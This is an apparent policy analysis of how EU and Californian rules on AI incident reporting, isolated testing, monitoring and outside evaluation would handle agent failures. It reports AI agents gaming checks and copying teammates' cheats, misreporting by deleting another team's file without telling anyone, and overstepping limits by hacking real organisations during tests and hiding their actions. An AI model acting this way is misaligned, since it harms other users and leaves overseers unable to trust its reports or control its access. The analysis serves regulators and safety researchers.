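Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes it partly as an early warning system to help authorities notice harmful patterns. In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object that the draft assumes one system failing on one occasion, so it would miss harm that arises between systems or builds up over time.

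Pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market reacted to each other, and prices rose although nobody had agreed to raise them. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to each other and reduced the total value of shares by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes, though prices recovered most of the loss the same day. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that state-linked hackers had split a cyberattack into tasks that each looked harmless, so that its model Claude would carry them out.

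The first two examples involve much simpler programs than today's agents, and the third involves human attackers. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" could also cover a chain of several systems. It is harder to decide who has to report. Suppose one company's agent wrongly forecasts a shortage of a medicine, the agents of five wholesalers buy up stock in response, and a hospital runs out. Patients suffer serious harm, so the definition may apply. But each wholesaler's agent did roughly what its owner wanted, and none of the five companies has seen a malfunction.

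Fernández Ashman and colleagues want the guidance to mention such interactions explicitly and to let users, researchers and whistleblowers report incidents confidentially. Reports from outsiders would help most in the medicine example, because the hospital would notice the harm first. The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, so the Commission has time to make both changes.

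*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) offers more direct evidence about modern agents. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automatic check. When agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they could see anyone else's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too.

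Rejecting a cheat did little to stop agents from cheating. Most agents copied a cheat even when its label said "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. On a new problem, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

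These were experiments rather than incidents between companies, but they show a weakness in any rule that treats an incident as over once someone has caught the offending agent. Other agents may already have learned from it, as they did from the message board in July.

### Four duties and five other failures

Rules written after the July attack could require AI developers to isolate their test environments, monitor their agents, report incidents quickly and let outsiders evaluate their models.

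These duties would be useful even if they only prevented repeats, because this type of failure has already recurred. Besides the incidents in May and June, both OpenAI and Anthropic said that summer that their models had hacked real organisations during routine safety tests, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One incident came to light at the UK's AI Security Institute, an outside evaluator. The institute had not told the models to avoid the internet, and its researchers were unsure when the agent realised that its actions were real. A duty to invite outside evaluators therefore needs an isolation rule that also applies to the evaluators.

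A harder test is whether the same duties would help against other kinds of failure. The first is cheating on ordinary tasks. The security company Gray Swan measured this in December 2026, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheated across 25 scenarios, for 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from Eastmoney's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

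| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI's low figures fit the changes it made to its training after July, but they don't prove those changes worked. Anthropic's models also did well, and the test did not compare OpenAI's models with and without the new training. If the figures carried over to everyday work, an agent based on Astra would cheat on about 8 tasks in 1,000, and one based on Gemini 3.8 Flash on 628. The scenarios probably offer more temptation than most real tasks, so the rates in everyday work may be lower.

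The other four failures are also documented. In one influence campaign, a Russian network called Pravda planted pro-Kremlin stories that several AI models repeated as fact. Propagandists can also use chatbots to write such stories. Vulnerable users have also been harmed, as in the suicides that preceded California's law on companion chatbots.

The medical example is a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its predictions with patient records at a Michigan hospital system. The program missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. The final type of failure is harm that arises from interactions between different firms' agents, and the nearest documented case is the German fuel prices.

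The entries in the next table are judgments based on these cases, and nobody has tested them.

| Failure | Isolated tests | Monitoring of agents | Fast reporting | Outside evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence campaigns | No: they use products already on sale | Partly: a company can spot accounts that order propaganda in bulk, but not planted stories | Partly: a warning helps other companies, if a campaign counts as an incident | Partly: testers can check known false stories, but not future ones |
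| Cheating on ordinary tasks | No: agents at work need access to real files | Yes: the same checks can look for cheating | No: single cases are too small and too numerous | Yes: Gray Swan measured it from outside |
| Harm to vulnerable users | No: it happens in private conversations | Partly: the monitor would have to look for distress instead of forbidden actions | Partly: a death counts, but the company may hear of it late | Partly: testers can pose as a distressed user, but rarely for months |
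| Errors in medical use | No: the hospital is already using the product | No: a wrong prediction breaks no rule and looks like a right one | Partly: someone has to notice the error first | Yes: outside researchers found the missed sepsis cases |
| Failures across firms' agents | No: the agents meet only in use | Partly: each firm sees only its own agents | Partly: an authority could combine several firms' reports | Partly: testers could study agents together, but usually test one model |

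Isolated testing most directly addresses what went wrong in July, but it does not help with the other five failures. Outside evaluation helps at least partly with all of them, and fast reporting with four. As after Chernobyl, a duty to report covers more kinds of failure than a fix for the part that failed.

The wording of a duty can greatly change what it covers. The isolation rule could require companies to give agents only the access that each task needs, both in tests and at work. That wording could also have protected the file that Gray Swan's agent deleted, because an agent without permission to delete other teams' files can't cheat that way.

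The broader duties also have weaknesses. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's evaluations of what models can do. A model may seem to have solved a difficult task when it has exploited a flaw in the test, so an evaluator has to inspect how it reached its answers.

Küsters doubts that monitoring agents' reasoning offers much practical protection, because finding a warning sign in one record is much easier than identifying the records that warrant an alarm among millions. If a monitor checked a million records a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, staff would face about 1,000 false alarms daily and might well miss the few real ones.

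### Should rules wait for evidence?

California's SB 53 offers some support for the view that AI changes too fast for rules based on past incidents. It covers models whose training used more than 10²⁶ calculations, but LawAI expects more efficient models below that threshold to become more capable than today's best. It is not publicly known whether the main model behind the July attack was above the threshold. LawAI would therefore apply the duty to all of a large developer's models.

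That argument is stronger for technical thresholds than for types of failure. Models' abilities have grown quickly, but the same types of failure have persisted. AI agents attacked outside systems in May, June and July of 2026, and the fake nude pictures that led to the EU's ban in 2026 had been a known problem since 2023. A rule against either failure would not have been out of date within a year.

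Others worry that rules written without evidence will target imagined harms. Governor Newsom vetoed California's stricter AI bill in 2024, objecting that it was not based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani et al., 2024) called for policy that reflects a scientific understanding of AI's risks, though it also called for governments to help produce that understanding. The concern is reasonable, since a rule against a nonexistent danger costs money and can distract people from real ones.

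Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that demanding too much proof leads governments to systematically neglect some risks. They note that calls for more evidence also helped delay the regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. They think regulation should first aim to find evidence, and they list 15 ways to do so. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

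An invented example shows why a rule that produces evidence can be a good compromise. Suppose a danger has a 3% chance of being real. If real, it would cost $2 billion a year, and a design rule costing $50 million a year would prevent half of that. Adopting the rule immediately would lose $20 million a year on average, because its expected benefit is only 3% of $1 billion, or $30 million.

Suppose a reporting duty costs $5 million and reveals within a year whether the danger is real. The government can then adopt the design rule only if the danger is real, for an average gain of $28.5 million a year. If the danger had a 20% chance of being real, adopting the design rule immediately would gain $150 million a year on average, and waiting for the reports would give up the first year's gain.

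The example assumes that reports can settle the question and that no catastrophe happens in the first year. Neither is certain for AI. Even so, LawAI makes a similar case for mandatory reporting, arguing that observing real incidents can settle both political and factual disagreements about a technology whose development is hard to predict.

A third view gives priority to resilience, society's ability to withstand harm whatever its cause. Narayanan and Kapoor take this position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), partly because resilience does not require anyone to predict how AI will develop. The July attack gives this view some support, because Hugging Face noticed and contained the attack with its own security measures, which would also have been useful against human hackers.

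But resilience puts much of the burden on potential victims, many of whom have fewer resources than an AI company or a software platform. Better computer security does little to protect a teenager in a long conversation with a chatbot. Resilience measures can also be badly calibrated. In the Flash Crash, the main American share index fell by about 9%, too little to trigger the trading halts that exchanges had introduced after the crash of 1987. Regulators afterwards added halts for individual shares.

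The three views conflict less over reporting and outside evaluation than over detailed design rules, because reporting and evaluation produce evidence and don't depend on a precise prediction of the next failure. They conflict most over burdensome restrictions against a danger that has not yet appeared, such as a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model in its own research.

### A duty to look for unlisted risks

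The EU has tried to write a rule that covers dangers nobody has listed. Developers of the most capable models can voluntarily sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI has signed it, but Meta declined in 2025.

A company that signs must first list the risks its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In doing so, it has to consider serious incidents and near misses, including those that involve similar models. It then decides which risks are "systemic", meaning that they come from the abilities of the most advanced models and could have a significant and widespread effect in the EU. Four risks are always on the list:

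- Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- Loss of human control over a model
- Large-scale cyberattacks
- Manipulation of people's behaviour or beliefs on a large scale

The company writes scenarios for each risk, analyses them and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds protections and repeats the process. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the code could meaningfully improve safety if enough companies adopt it.

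The code handles some of the failures in the table well. Influence campaigns fall under manipulation. The code gives public mental health as an example of a risk to consider, which should cover harm to vulnerable users. It also lists collusion or conflict with other AI systems as a possible source of risk, so a careful company would think about other firms' agents.

Medical errors and ordinary cheating fit less well. A program that misses patients with sepsis may not be an advanced model. The model that cheated most in Gray Swan's tests is from Google's cheaper Flash series, so it is hard to argue that the risk comes specifically from the most advanced abilities. Other rules, such as those for medical devices, would have to cover these failures.

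The code came out a year before the July attack and already mentioned most of the elements involved, including cyberattacks, loss of control, models that collude and the need for sandboxes. This is good evidence that experts can anticipate a type of failure before it makes the news. They did not anticipate every detail, since the code asks for sandboxes mainly to stop a model from copying itself out, rather than to protect other organisations. OpenAI had signed the code, but the attack still happened. Like WHO's regulations in 2020, the code was broad enough, but its effect depended on how people applied it.

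The code's main weakness, which the North Sea safety cases share, is that the company analyses its own risks. A company is supposed to use independent outside evaluators, but it may go ahead without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether a risk is acceptable.

The code does, however, require each company to review its safety framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if there are signs that the framework is no longer adequate, such as a serious incident or near miss involving a similar model. One company's accident can therefore prompt a review at another, much as American railways learned from each other's accidents. Where scientific data are lacking, companies should also consider current trends in AI development when they identify risks. This is sensible because it requires them to investigate a possible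 danger without assuming it is real.

### Can incident databases supply the near misses?

A company knows about its own near misses, but it can learn about other companies' only if somebody collects and shares them.

Public databases of AI incidents partly do this job. The OECD's monitor had an entry on the Hugging Face break-in by 20 July, the day before OpenAI disclosed its part. The entry describes the attacker only as "an autonomous AI agent" and lists what it reached, including internal data and login details. The entry appeared quickly, but because it was based on public information, it could not have included the warning signs that OpenAI's staff had noticed in May.

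METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is smaller and more selective. It contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and rates how far each agent went beyond its task and how much it tried to hide what it did. In 25 of the cases, the agent did both. These ratings make the collection useful for studying concealment, which a count of damage would miss, but because the cases were selected, they cannot show how common such behaviour is.

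A third collection comes closer to the flood of minor reports that aviation safety depends on. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* contains 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents, which its creators gathered from public posts and sorted with a language model. Nobody has verified the reports. The software rated the harm in each one:

| Harm | Reports | Share |
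|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1,468 | 40.7% |
| Minor, with a loss that users could recover | 1,373 | 38.1% |
| Significant | 618 | 17.1% |
| Severe | 121 | 3.4% |
| Not rated | 27 | 0.7% |

The collection has about 23 negligible or minor reports for each severe one, which is encouraging because near-miss reporting suits mistakes that are usually minor. It includes 622 reports of destructive actions, 237 of unauthorised access and 73 of unauthorised communication. Someone who had studied the access and communication reports before July might have guessed that agents would one day combine the two.

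The reports come largely from websites that programmers use, so they include little about patients or lonely teenagers. They also can't show how likely the next failure is to be new. The Good-Turing method estimates that chance from the number of categories with just one report. The site has none, because its software sorts every report into a few broad groups, so the estimate would be zero. A new kind of failure would probably be filed under "other misalignment", which already accounts for 43% of the reports. Analysts looking for new dangers should start by reading the individual reports in that category.

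None of these collections offers the protection that NASA's aviation system gives to people who report their own mistakes. Under the EU code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the company can still face a penalty. LawAI suggests that the EU could create a "safe harbor" like the one in aviation. In a softer version, the AI Office would promise to treat companies that report all their incidents as acting in good faith.

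Protection for developers who report incidents would need limits, because a developer has far more control over its AI systems than a pilot has over a confusing chart. An AI scheme could exclude deliberate violations and accidents, as NASA's does. OpenAI could then have safely reported its agents' forbidden internet access in May, but it would not have been protected for the attack in July.
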